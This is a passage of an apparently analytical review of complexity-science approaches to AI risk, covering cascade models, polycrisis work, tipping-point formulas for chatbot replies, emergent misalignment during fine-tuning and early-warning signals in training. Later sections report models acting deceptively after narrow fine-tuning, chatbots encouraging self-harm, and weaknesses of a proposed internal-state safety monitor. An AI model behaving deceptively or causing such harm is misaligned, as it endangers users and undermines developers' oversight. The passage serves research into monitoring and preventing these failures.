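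Firms can also design around any fixed category. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, expects developers to split up or rebrand systems to stay below regulatory thresholds, so that compliance rises while the harm moves elsewhere. He infers this from firms' incentives, not from measured cases. Paz also complains that writers on AI policy often use complexity as "a rhetorical label" for anything difficult or uncertain. He wants regulators to test rules in simulations before imposing them.

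Some of the vocabulary of cascades has since appeared in documents that developers may use to comply. In July 2025 the European Commission published its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code for developers. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of what the EU expects from leading developers. METR (2025), which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, then drew mainly on that chapter to write an example safety framework for a hypothetical developer. In it, METR identifies four main systemic risks, including large-scale cyberattack, by their potential for "cascading effects", their uneven impact or the difficulty of containing them.

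This is weak evidence that the complexity papers influenced anyone, since the Act's recital on chain reactions came before them. The law is also moving far more slowly than it should if the pandemic argument is right. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, the Commission did not publish draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems until May 2026, 21 months after the Act entered into force.

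### Attractors and an AI observatory

The study group that New America convened uses terms from dynamical systems theory. An attractor is a state or pattern towards which a system tends, and its basin is the range of conditions from which the system ends up there. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a small push, but a harder push can send it over the rim and into another bowl. LaForge and colleagues ask whether governments could push the world out of a harmful basin and into a better one. They look for leverage points, where a modest intervention has a large effect, and cite the economic order that followed the Second World War as an example. In their account, its architects turned agreements between pairs of countries into a global system by requiring each country to extend its best trading terms to all the others.

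The example shows that leverage points exist, but historians can recognise one only in hindsight. To find one in advance, a researcher would need to describe the possible states of the AI industry and the forces that keep it in its current state. LaForge and colleagues do not attempt this. They name training data and computing power as leverage points because AI development depends on both and a few large firms control most of them. A researcher who studies monopolies would probably identify the same two points without using complex systems science.

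They also recommend that governments pool money for shared computing centres and data collections, and propose a network of public research hubs on the scale of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The network would be funded by wealth taxes, charges on AI companies' excess profits or tiny taxes on AI transactions. The complexity argument is that concentrated research prevents corrective feedback, because if a handful of firms decide what to study, outsiders may be unable to discover a problem and push back. This is plausible, and outside researchers could certainly help to check safety claims. But the paper also lists both "concentration of power" and "proliferation" among the features that make AI hard to govern, and cheaper access to computing power would reduce the first but might increase the second. Only a model that weighed both effects could show which matters more for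 catastrophic risk.

The proposed Global AI Observatory would be a neutral scientific body that assesses risks and keeps a database of incidents. LaForge and colleagues adopted the idea from Wendell Wallach and Anja Kaspersen, who put it forward in 2023, rather than deriving it from complexity science. They add that the observatory should look for thresholds, the events and measurements that would indicate that AI had entered a state of unacceptable risk. This is the most distinctive use of complexity science in their paper and would be valuable if it worked, but they do not suggest what the observatory should measure.

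The rest of their programme relies more heavily on analogy. They support hotlines between rival powers, partly to reduce AI-driven nuclear threats, because they think all complex systems need regular communication, from ants touching antennae to traders watching prices. The case for hotlines doesn't need this analogy, since the United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963 without it. LaForge and colleagues also describe liability law, which lets people sue for damage, as negative feedback, because a company that must pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. They want AI companies to face such claims and oppose any blanket exemption. That would help with ordinary injuries, but a court can only order compensation afterwards, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions.

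### Simulating slow harms

Of the three research teams, only Kondor and colleagues ran a model of their own. They simulated a social network of 2,000 people, 30% of them from a minority, in which members of both groups mostly preferred to connect with their own group. The PageRank algorithm ranked everyone by how well connected they were, much as search engines have ranked websites. At each step, the researchers replaced five random links with new ones that were more likely to point to highly ranked people, then recalculated the ranking.

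The minority was 30% of the population but made up only 23.4% of the top tenth at the start. After 60 steps it made up 21.8%, a loss of about three people in a top tenth of 200. The gap grew more noticeably further down the ranking. To get a shortlist with 30% minority candidates, an employer would have had to include the top 56% of people at the start and the top 71% at the end.

The experiment identifies a mechanism and measures its effect, which Kolt and LaForge do not attempt, but the effect is fairly small. Most of the shortfall in the top tenth came from the original pattern of friendships, before any feedback, and the researchers did not compare the result with a real network. Karimi says in the Complexity Science Hub's *Experts Urge Complex Systems Approach to Assess AI Risks* that long-term risks "can escalate exponentially over time", but a fall of 1.6 percentage points over 60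 steps does not show exponential growth.

Their main real-world case is the algorithm that the exams regulator Ofqual used in 2020, after the pandemic cancelled school exams in Britain. Teachers' own predictions would have given the top grade, A*, to 13.9% of entries, compared with 7.7% in earlier years. To prevent this inflation, Ofqual adjusted grades using each school's past results and its teachers' rankings of their pupils. About 40% of students got at least one grade lower than they could reasonably expect, and pupils in poor areas did worst. The government then abandoned the results. Ofqual had checked for bias beforehand. Its officials worried about inflated grades, while people who responded to its consultation worried more about students who would lose a university place through no fault of their own.

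Kondor and colleagues conclude that the people who assess a risk largely determine which risks they find. They recommend "competency groups", small panels of experts and people with direct experience of a problem. The idea comes from an English community that had rejected the Environment Agency's flood defences. Scientists and residents worked through the flood models together and devised a scheme to store water upstream, which other places in the region copied. This is a good precedent for public participation, but it offers little evidence on whether laypeople could assess a language model that its own developers don't understand. The recommendation also rests more on the politics of expertise than on the simulation, and people have argued for public consultation on many other grounds.

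### Fast harms and slow ones

The three groups disagree about what regulators should fear most. Kolt and colleagues prioritize failures that spread quickly through connected systems, and are the most explicit that the result could be catastrophic. LaForge and colleagues worry about global stability, but their recommendations are mostly about who controls AI and who benefits from it. Kondor and colleagues argue that systemic risk comes from many harmful uses that add up over decades to a society at odds with its own values, and they reject the idea that it means a single transformative event in the future.

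The slow version could still end in catastrophe. Kondor and colleagues cite historical research on societies where elites enriched themselves and inequality and instability rose together. Some of them went through crises with enormous human costs. If AI concentrates wealth and power in the same way, it could contribute to accumulative risk. But their simulation covers only a ranking, not the long chain of events from unequal visibility to political collapse, so it cannot show how likely that outcome is. They are agnostic about human extinction, noting that some people read the lack of evidence for it as a sign that the risk is unrealistic, and others as a limitation of the methods for assessing risk.

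These priorities place conflicting demands on regulators. A danger that doubles every few days calls for officials who can issue orders at once, probably with the help of automated monitoring. Competency groups need time, and the flood project worked partly because it slowed people down and stopped them from jumping to conclusions. A government could combine the two by asking such groups to agree in advance on the warning signs that would justify an emergency order, much as a town decides before a flood how high the river must rise before people leave. For AI, it would also need a measurement that indicates an approaching catastrophe as river height indicates an approaching flood. The closest any of the three papers comes is the minority's share of top rankings, which measures inequality instead.

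## Cascading failure in interdependent networks

Network scientists can calculate, at least in theory, how much damage two linked networks will absorb before both collapse. Their standard illustration is the blackout of 28 September 2003, when the power lines into Italy from neighbouring countries failed and almost the whole country went dark. The physicist Sergey Buldyrev and his colleagues described in *Nature* in 2010 how failures spread between power stations and the computer network that helped to control them. Stations that shut down cut off electricity to communication servers, and the loss of those servers caused more stations to shut down. The preprint *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) had already set out the mathematics.

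### Two networks that need each other

The model has two networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes. A could be power stations and B the computers that control them. Within each network, links join nodes at random. Each node in A also depends on one node in B, which depends on it in return, so if either fails, both do. A node works only while it belongs to its network's giant component, the one cluster that still holds a sizeable share of the network's nodes.

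A cascade begins when a random share of the nodes in network A fails, leaving a share p. The failed nodes' partners in network B fail with them. The lost links cut some of A's remaining nodes off from the giant component, so those fail too, along with their partners in B. Because B's links connect different pairs of nodes than A's do, these failures cut off other nodes in B, whose partners in A then fail. Failures keep spreading between the networks until the surviving nodes form one cluster that is connected in both, or until no nodes survive.

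If the nodes in each network have k links on average, the share P that survives satisfies

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

The term e^(−kP) is the chance that none of a node's links leads to the surviving cluster. A node survives if the initial failure missed it, which has probability p, and if it has at least one link to the cluster in A and its partner has one in B. For a single network the equation is P = p(1 − e^(−kP)), without the square. With four links per node, the two equations give these results:

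| Nodes left after the initial failure | Survivors in a single network | Survivors in two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 96% |
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% |

The coupled pair looks only somewhat weaker than the single network until the initial failure has removed more than a third of the nodes. Losing another 1% of the nodes then destroys it. The threshold is p = 2.4554/k, or about 0.61, where P drops from about 0.31 to zero. The single network shrinks smoothly and loses its giant component only at p = 1/k, or 0.25. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) describes this contrast more generally, with isolated networks breaking up continuously and interdependent ones abruptly.

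The collapse is abrupt because two interdependent networks cannot sustain a small surviving cluster. Suppose the cluster has shrunk to 1% of the nodes. In a single network, a node has about a 4% chance of having a link to the cluster, which is enough to hold it together if most nodes escaped the initial failure. In the coupled pair, the cluster falls apart because a node and its partner both need a link, and the chance that both have one is only about 0.15%.

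A cascade can also slow down before it speeds up again. In the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, if 60% of nodes remain after the initial failure, slightly too few for the pair of networks to survive, 53% still work after one stage, 43% after two and 36% after four. In the eighth stage, only about 1.4% of the nodes fail, and 30% still work. An operator could reasonably conclude that the worst was over. But the losses then grow again, and by the fifteenth stage no giant component is left. The slowdown lasts longer the closer the system is to its threshold.

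Buldyrev and colleagues found that well-connected hubs, which make a single network more robust to random failures, do not protect a coupled pair. A hub in one network may depend on a node in the other that has only one or two links, and it fails when that node is cut off. For the same average number of links per node, a network with more hubs also has more weakly connected nodes. A company that adds hubs to make its computer network sturdier could therefore make the coupled system more fragile.

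### What the model leaves out

The collapse depends on the assumption that every node needs its partner, but operators can often run real power stations by hand, and many servers have batteries or generators. A companion paper with the same title, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), also covers partly dependent networks. If random failures hit both networks equally and nodes have four links on average, the same mathematics produces an abrupt collapse only when more than half of the nodes depend on a partner. Below that level, the pair declines smoothly. Engineers could therefore prevent a sudden collapse without removing every dependence.

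The *Nature* paper illustrated the cascade with data on Italy's power and internet networks, but its formula describes random networks, not the Italian grid. Real grids also behave differently from the model, because lines fail when they carry too much current and a region cut off from the main grid can sometimes supply itself. Buldyrev and colleagues found very close agreement between their equations and computer simulations of random networks. This confirms the mathematics, but a grid operator cannot use it to determine how close a real system is to its threshold.

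The model does not include repairs, so a station that briefly loses its connection counts as failed, just like one that has burned down. In Italy, the stations were still standing, and engineers restored power to the country within about a day.

### Helbing's recovery budget

In *Globally networked risks and how to respond* (2013), Dirk Helbing of ETH Zurich extends the argument to the global economy. He uses "hyper-risk" for the danger that arises when different kinds of system, such as energy, food, finance and communications, depend on one another. He argues that such systems can fail even if everyone in them is competent and well-meaning. In a very dense crowd, for example, accidental pushes pass from body to body and add up until people fall and others fall on top of them. The cause is the density of the crowd, so better behaviour doesn't prevent this.

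Helbing's simulation adds repair, which the Buldyrev model lacks. It places 2,500 nodes on a square grid, with a few extra links between distant nodes. At each step, an infected node has an 8% chance of infecting each neighbour. Infected nodes can recover, but each recovery costs 80 units of money, and each healthy node earns one unit per step. A fully healthy population can pay for about 31 recoveries per step. As the infection spreads, income falls and total recovery costs rise, and once the savings run out, the infection spreads explosively.

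If every node became infected, none would earn the money for recovery, and the simulated society would stay ill permanently. A temporary disruption could become lasting in this way, because the damage destroys the means of repairing it. But Helbing chose the costs and infection rates to illustrate the mechanism, and did not estimate them from any real society. A real society in crisis can also borrow, receive help from abroad and stop less urgent spending.

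Helbing recommends stopping cascades while they are small, even if they do not yet look threatening. He also recommends backup systems that work on different principles from the main system, so that one fault cannot disable both, and weak points designed to break, as a fuse is. These are ordinary engineering measures, useful whether or not his broader claims are right. He asks whether humanity has built a "global time bomb", in which a single local failure could set off a chain reaction. He thinks this might lead to catastrophes such as a collapse of information systems, a pandemic or another global conflict. He presents these as possibilities to investigate, without estimating how likely they are or whether civilisation could recover.

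Helbing's argument in 2013 already included computers that act without human approval. He described communication networks whose components "increasingly make autonomous decisions" and pointed to automated trading in the stock-market crash of May 2010. He wrote before companies deployed language models, so his paper is evidence about tightly coupled technology in general.

### The Cascade Institute on polycrisis and AI

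The Cascade Institute calls a set of global crises that worsen one another a polycrisis. Its main quantitative tool, described in *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5* (Homer-Dixon, 2025), combines many human judgements about 11 global systems, using a method called cross-impact balance analysis. Researchers judge how each possible future of one system would help or hinder each possible future of another. A program then searches for combinations of futures that reinforce one another. The Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model* presents the results as stable patterns, good or catastrophic, that the world could settle into by 2040.

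The method can include political and social influences that engineers could not put on a wiring diagram. Its weakness is that a scenario can be consistent without being likely. For example, if the researchers assume that economic decline strengthens authoritarian governments, the program will tend to produce scenarios that contain both, so those scenarios are not evidence for the assumption. Critics of the polycrisis idea also point out that crises often prompt innovation and cooperation instead of further crises.

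Other attempts to chart global risks also depend on opinion. *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (2013) simulates cascades among the risks in a World Economic Forum report, using the report's data on how likely each risk is and how strongly it influences the others. If those data are right, the simulation can identify which risks would most destabilise the system. Helbing reprints an earlier Forum map, which includes "threats from new technologies" and links risks according to how connected people perceive them to be. Experts' perceptions are worth collecting, but experts can overlook dependencies that an engineer would find by disconnecting part of a system.

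The institute's most detailed work on AI concerns banks and insurers. *AI and Data Centre Risks for Canadian Financial Institutions* (Collins, 2026) covers three layers of risk. First, firms increasingly depend on AI systems and a handful of American-owned cloud providers. Second, they have invested heavily in markets whose growth relies on AI, which energy and water shortages could limit. Third, AI's effects on the rest of society could also harm them. In its summary of the report, the Cascade Institute (2026) warns that a single geopolitical shock could disrupt supply chains, market valuations and regulation at once.

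Other publications by the institute's researchers discuss AI more briefly. One is a thought experiment about whether an AI agent named Max could run an economy better than markets. A newspaper article about Moltbook, a website where AI agents post messages to one another, argues that the most imminent threat is chaos and a lack of accountability. These are mostly concerns about economic damage and disorder. A bank that loses its cloud provider has a serious problem, but it would not be a catastrophe unless other harms followed.

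### Shared models and shared failures

AI could cause many systems to fail together without any failure spreading between them. If hundreds of firms run their services on the same foundation model, a fault in that model can affect them all at once. Engineers call this a common-mode failure rather than a cascade.

Suppose 100 services each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, one service fails per day on average, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in a million. If all 100 depend on one model, and that model has a 1% daily chance of failing, the average is still one service failure per day, but all 100 fail together about three or four times a year. A regulator who looked only at average reliability would see no difference between the two.

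A common-mode failure can also start a cascade. In the Buldyrev model with four links per node, both networks collapse if more than about 39% of the nodes in one of them fail at the start. Separate accidents would almost never disable that many nodes of a large network at once. But if a random 40% of one network's nodes ran on the same AI model and it failed everywhere, the cascade would destroy both networks. The networks in this calculation are hypothetical, but it shows why shared models and interdependence are more dangerous together than separately.

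Experimental evidence suggests that models can have widely shared weaknesses. Kolt and colleagues cite research in which models that produced insecure computer code also tended to give malicious advice and act deceptively in unrelated settings. They also note that an attack that works on one model may work on others with a similar design. These findings make common-mode failures plausible. However, Kolt and colleagues argue from the properties of models and do not measure how often services that share a model have failed together. To predict simultaneous failures, a researcher would also need to know how many services use each model and whether they can switch to another.

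### AI as a link between infrastructures

AI may also connect systems that used to fail separately. If a water company used AI to manage the water that cools a data centre, and that data centre ran the AI, the water supply and the data centre would depend on each other, as in the Buldyrev model. Kolt and colleagues give a version of this example. The danger would be smaller if staff could still operate the pumps by hand.

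In 2021 the sustainability researcher Victor Galaz and his colleagues surveyed the spread of AI in farming, forestry and the extraction of marine resources. They listed cascading failures among the possible systemic risks, along with the loss of resilience that greater efficiency can bring. For example, if many farms relied on the same automated advice, one bad recommendation could damage harvests across a region. Farms that made their own decisions would be less efficient but less likely to fail in the same season. The survey does not map the actual dependencies among farms, suppliers and AI systems.

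*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an expert assessment from Germany's computer science society, argues that AI's most serious environmental effects may come from its integration into industry and infrastructure, more than from the electricity and water it uses. It describes how conditions such as concentrated ownership and weak regulation allow harms to spread and become harder to reverse. For instance, AI can make an activity cheaper, so people do more of it, which can cancel out the saving in resources.

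Schön and colleagues base their framework on a review of existing literature and six interviews, two each on agriculture and biodiversity, oil and gas, and waste management. They describe the interviews as illustrations, not empirical evidence. They also report a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that data centres' demand for power will rise from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 gigawatts in 2030, with AI accounting for around 70% of it. The projection indicates that AI will rely more heavily on the grid, but it does not cover how much the grid will rely on AI. Failures can pass back and forth only if each depends on the other.

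None of these works measures a real network of dependencies between AI and essential services. Buldyrev et al. solve equations for random networks, and Helbing simulates an invented network. The polycrisis model and the study of the World Economic Forum's risks use networks built from human judgements. Kolt et al., Galaz et al. and Schön et al. describe ways AI systems could depend on one another or on infrastructure.

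### From disruption to extinction

In the failure-mode analysis *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) accept that cascades are real but point out that the Buldyrev results "do not themselves establish a pathway to extinction or permanent civilizational loss". Applying the results to real infrastructure requires evidence about its actual dependencies and protections. Concluding that an infrastructure collapse would end humanity also requires a separate argument for why people could not survive and rebuild. Populations are spread across the world and live in different circumstances, and even enormous past disasters have left survivors who recovered.

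Their analysis divides the risk into parts. Let C be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation caused by AI, and let Q be the chance that humanity avoids every permanent loss if C happens. A permanent loss could be extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation or the lasting loss of human influence over the future. The probability of such a loss is then

P(C) × (1 − Q) + the probability of a permanent loss without C

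The last term covers outcomes such as a gradual loss of control with no sudden disaster. If, to use invented numbers, P(C) were 10% and Q were 99%, the risk of permanent loss through a catastrophe would be 0.1%. If Q were only 50%, that risk would be 5%. Network models of cascades can help estimate P(C), but a model without repair, such as Buldyrev's, contains no information about Q.

This objection is right about extinction, but it is weaker against other catastrophes, because mass death is a catastrophe even if civilisation later recovers. A blackout that lasted a day would kill relatively few people, but one that lasted for months across a continent could kill a great many, because water pumps, hospitals and food deliveries all need power. To argue that such an event is possible, one has to show only that recovery would take longer than the stocks of food, clean water, medicine and fuel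 would last, not that it would be impossible.

Helbing's simulation suggests where a disruption might become much harder to reverse. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar loop, in which a communications failure slows the crews trying to repair it. AI could make such a loop worse if engineers came to depend on it to diagnose faults, or if the people who knew how to run a plant without it had retired. AI could also shorten a crisis by finding faults quickly and coordinating repairs.

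Some of the missing evidence could be collected. Regulators could require operators of essential services to report which models and cloud providers they use, and whether their services can run without them. Researchers could then map the real dependencies and calculate how much simultaneous failure the network would tolerate. Operators could also switch off a shared model during a planned exercise and record how far the disruption spread and how long staff took to restore service. Sienicki and Sienicki propose estimating such intermediate quantities, including the chance that people detect a danger in time and the chance that they stop it after detecting it.

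Exercises and local incidents cannot fully show how recovery would go after a global disaster, because a town recovers partly with help from unharmed places, and a global disaster would leave fewer of them. Sienicki and Sienicki also emphasise that a long failure to recover would not prove that recovery was impossible. Someone who claims that a cascade would end civilisation for good needs to identify what would stop the survivors from ever rebuilding, such as the loss of fertile land or of knowledge that nobody could rediscover. For extinction, they also need to explain how the disaster would reach people who depend very little on the failed networks.

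## Tipping points inside a single language model

People can stop a cascade only if they have time to notice it. The physicist Neil Johnson studied markets where cascades happen too fast for people to notice. He later turned to language models, and he thinks a simple formula can predict when a model's answer will go wrong. Other researchers look for abrupt changes during training, when a developer could still act on a warning.

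### Market crashes too fast for people

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes. They counted an event if a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 events, a dozen or more per trading day, including a crash that lasted 25 milliseconds.

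The sizes of events longer than a second followed a power law, a heavy-tailed pattern also seen in slower price movements. The pattern broke down when the researchers included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and spikes shorter than about 950 milliseconds. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to notice that her king is in checkmate. The researchers concluded that machines alone set the price during events shorter than these thresholds.

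Their model attributes the crashes to crowding. Each trader remembers the last m price movements and picks from 2^(m+1) possible strategies. Very fast algorithms have to be simple, so m is small and many traders end up with the same strategy by accident. The model's formulas give typical price fluctuations of about 30 units for 1,000 traders choosing among 8,192 strategies, and at least 144 units when the same traders have only 16 strategies.

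Later work casts doubt on this explanation. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, examined 5,529 such events from 2007 and 2008. In about 60% of them, a single large order that a human trader could have placed moved the price by at least 0.5%. Their data recorded times only to the nearest second, but Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, reached a similar view using much more finely timed data from 2014 and 2021. They think the main cause is a brief shortage of offers to buy or sell, whoever is trading, though they do not rule out other causes.

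Johnson's explanation is therefore doubtful, but some market events do finish before anyone can react. These events are far from catastrophic. After the much larger crash of May 2010, which took minutes, the exchanges cancelled some trades, and regulators later limited how far prices could move in a short period.

### A formula for when an answer goes wrong

Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, asked when a model's output will turn from good to bad partway through a reply. A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. The dot product of two arrows is large when they are long and point the same way. A component called an attention head uses dot products to compare the latest word with all the words so far, then averages their arrows, giving exponentially more weight to better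 matches. Real models have many attention heads in many layers, along with other components, but Johnson and Huo kept a single head and had it choose whichever next word best matched the average.

Let P be the prompt, G good content and B bad content. If P matches G better than B, the head produces G, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Each new G pulls the average away from P and towards G. This is harmless unless G matches B better than it matches itself. In that case every good word also adds to the score of the bad one, and B eventually wins. For a prompt that contains no good words already, the number of good words before the change is approximately

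n* = e^(P·G − G·G) × P·(G − B) / G·(B − G)

The term P·(G − B) measures how strongly the prompt favours good content, and G·(B − G) measures how strongly each good word favours bad content. With the invented values P·G = 2, P·B = 1.6, G·G = 1 and G·B = 1.1, n* is 10.9, so the head produces 11 good words before it turns bad. If the prompt matched both kinds of content more strongly, with P·G = 3 and P·B = 2.6, the head would produce 30 good words first. Good content is only metastable in this model, and once the output turns bad it stays bad.

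G can match B better than it matches itself only if B's arrow is longer than G's. If all the arrows had the same length, no reply could tip in this way, so whether real models tip by this mechanism depends on the lengths of their internal vectors as well as their directions.

The 2025 paper does not test the formula on a real model. In its worked example, the formula gives n* = 10 and a simulation of the head agrees exactly, but the simulation performs the same algebra. Johnson and Huo also used the formula to examine whether being polite to a chatbot helps, a question raised in newspapers. They concluded that it makes almost no difference, because "please" and "thank you" point in directions unrelated to good or bad content.

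### Tests on real models

The first test on real models came in February 2026, in Johnson and Huo's *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*. They used six models with 124 million to 410 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. To locate G and B in each model, they averaged its internal vectors for six good phrases and six bad ones. They then predicted whether bad content would appear immediately or after a delay.

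The formula was right in 16 of 18 combinations of model and question. But most replies turned bad immediately, so someone who always guessed "immediately" would have been right in 13. A guesser with that success rate would get 16 or more right about 9% of the time, so the result is at best weak evidence that the formula does better.

Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, added Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters. They asked the models whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. The formula was right in 19 of 21 cases. They compared this with a coin toss, which is easier to beat than always guessing "immediately". They also let the model produce one token (a word or piece of a word) before they applied the formula, so when a reply went wrong at once, the prediction may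 have used part of the answer.

The same paper defines an order parameter, x = C·(B − G), where C is the average internal state of the conversation so far. The model should favour bad content when x is above zero. Like the traffic physicists' claim about density, this prediction specifies a quantity and its critical value. Johnson and Huo tracked x through the 36 layers of Pythia-12B. On a prompt about the flat Earth, x began slightly below zero, then became positive and grew to 405 times its early size. On a question about the capital of France, it grew only 25-fold.

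A safety monitor based on x would handle the word "not" poorly. In the February tests, the method classified two replies as bad although all their sentences were acceptable. Both contained denials such as "The Earth is not flat", which the model represents internally in much the same way as the false claim.

Evidence from commercial chatbots is less direct, because outsiders cannot inspect their internal vectors. Johnson and Huo analysed 207,443 chatbot replies from conversations with 19 people who reported psychological harm. They found that the share of earlier messages with bad content predicted a bad reply much better than the length of the conversation did. They had posted this prediction 11 months before the data came out, which counts in its favour. But the analysis used labels on messages and did not test the formula. A person who keeps returning to the same delusion could also produce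 a similar pattern. Johnson and Huo reply that persistent topics would make the whole history and the user's latest message equally predictive, whereas history had the larger effect. This is not conclusive, because the history measure is a share of many messages and the other measure records only one.

Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, extend the theory to any number of layers and concede that the single-head version made "massive over-simplifications". When they removed everything except attention from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, it still got stuck repeating itself. They argue that many such failures are a "foreseeable engineering risk", a phrase that would be useful in a lawsuit. But correctly sorting 19 of 21 cases into "immediate" and "delayed" is too little evidence for such a broad claim.

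The failures in these papers range from repetition to encouragement of self-harm and, in one chatbot study they cite, advice on rifles for someone who had named a political target. Some of these failures could lead to deaths, but a user or operator can end the conversation and start a new one without the accumulated text. The same mechanism would be more dangerous in an agent that worked for days and produced a long record that nobody read. No one has yet tested the formula or the order parameter on such an agent.

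### Misalignment that appears during fine-tuning

Johnson's formula applies to a model that is already trained, but a model can also change abruptly during training. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller set of examples, sometimes causes emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour begins to misbehave in unrelated settings. The experiments with insecure code that Kolt and colleagues cite are an example. Here "emergent" is meant only in the loose sense of "surprising".

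*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes experiments from 2025 in which researchers fine-tuned models to find when misalignment emerges. They used rank-1 LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a correction built from two lists of numbers. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, that means training 8,192 numbers instead of nearly 17 million, which makes it much easier to see what training has changed. In models of several families and sizes, the direction that produces misalignment formed within a narrow window of training steps. Other work from 2025 found that misaligned models developed similar internal representations of misalignment even when they were trained differently.

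If that holds generally, a developer could use the shared direction as an order parameter and watch it during training, alongside the usual tests of what the model writes. The checks would have to be frequent, because a model tested every 1,000 steps might behave well at one test and be misaligned at the next. Developers usually save copies of a model as they train it, so they can undo the change if they notice it before release. This makes the change much easier to reverse than the collapse of a fishery, unless the model passes its tests and misbehaves only later.

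### Early-warning signals and their limits

A warning before the change would be even better. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, a 2009 paper by the ecologist Marten Scheffer and his colleagues, explains how some systems provide one. As they approach a tipping point, the forces that return them to normal weaken, so they recover more slowly from small disturbances. Physicists call this critical slowing down.

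In a simple model, a system keeps a fraction a of its last deviation from normal at each step and receives a random shock with a variance of 1. The system's variance then settles at 1/(1 − a²). When a is 0.5, half of any disturbance disappears in one step and the variance is 1.33. When a is 0.9, about half remains after six steps and the variance is 5.26. At 0.99, the variance is about 50. An observer can therefore watch for growing fluctuations as a sign of slowing recovery, even without knowing the underlying forces.

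Fluctuations can grow for other reasons. If a stays at 0.5 and the shocks double in size, the variance rises from 1.33 to 5.33, almost the same increase as before, although the system is no closer to tipping. The observer can rule out this kind of false alarm by also measuring the correlation between successive values, which estimates a. This takes a lot of data, because successive values in a slow system are similar. With a at 0.9, a hundred measurements give only about as precise an estimate of the variance as ten independent ones.

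Some transitions may happen without recovery slowing first. A system in a metastable state can recover from small shocks as quickly as ever until one unusually large shock, or a chance run of small ones, pushes it into another state.

### Looking for warnings before grokking

Researchers have looked for early warnings in AI training mainly by studying grokking. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples but does badly on new ones, then after a long delay abruptly learns to handle the new ones too (*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, 2026). Grokking suits this research because it happens in networks small enough to train many times.

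*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports 13 training runs on SCAN, a task in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The runs used five learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment to the network. Twelve of the runs grokked, and in 11 of those the commutator defect, a measure of the geometry of the network's errors, rose sharply beforehand. This warning came about halfway to the transition at the highest learning rate and 2.6% of the way there at the lowest.

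The result is promising, but only one run failed to grok, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about false alarms. Very early warnings are also hard to use. At the lowest learning rate, the signal appeared around step 3,000 and grokking followed around step 115,000. The paper's fitted formula for the lead time is 0.149 × t^1.18, where t is the step at which grokking occurs. For t = 115,000, this gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the warning before the start of training, so the formula can't hold for longer runs.

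The commutator defect also does not measure slowing, so the SCAN runs did not test the signal that Scheffer and his colleagues described. Another paper on predicting grokking, *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), cites their work. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, Hennick and Corlouer came closer to testing the signal in 2026, with a quantity that detects critical slowing down before second-order transitions in training. In a second-order transition, a system changes continuously from one state to another, but in a first-order transition, two states coexist and the system jumps between them.

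Grokking may be a tipping point in which noise makes the network jump to a new state. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues, from a simplified network that can be solved mathematically, that the network stays stuck in a metastable state until noise in training knocks it out. The noise comes from estimating each adjustment from a small batch of examples. Larger batches reduce the noise, and the expected wait grows exponentially with batch size divided by learning rate. In the simplest version of this formula, doubling the batch size would turn a wait of 1,000 steps into one of a million. If this account is right, a warning based on slowing could miss grokking.

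The SCAN runs give this account little support. When the learning rate fell by a factor of 100, the wait grew 68-fold, from about 1,700 steps to 115,000. Smaller adjustments alone would lengthen the wait by roughly that much, and an exponential law would normally lengthen it far more. The networks and tasks differed, so this does not refute the theory. A direct test would vary the batch size and the learning rate separately in the same network.

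Researchers also disagree about what to measure. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking* uses the geometry of a network's adjustments as its order parameter, and compares training to systems that move towards a critical state on their own, as a growing sandpile does before an avalanche. *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) measures synergy, the information that neurons carry jointly but not in pairs, and reports that early peaks in synergy can predict whether a network will grok. Physicists agree on the order parameter for a magnet or a traffic jam, but each research group studying neural networks has proposed its own, and nobody has shown that any of them predicts a dangerous ability in a large model.

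### Developmental interpretability

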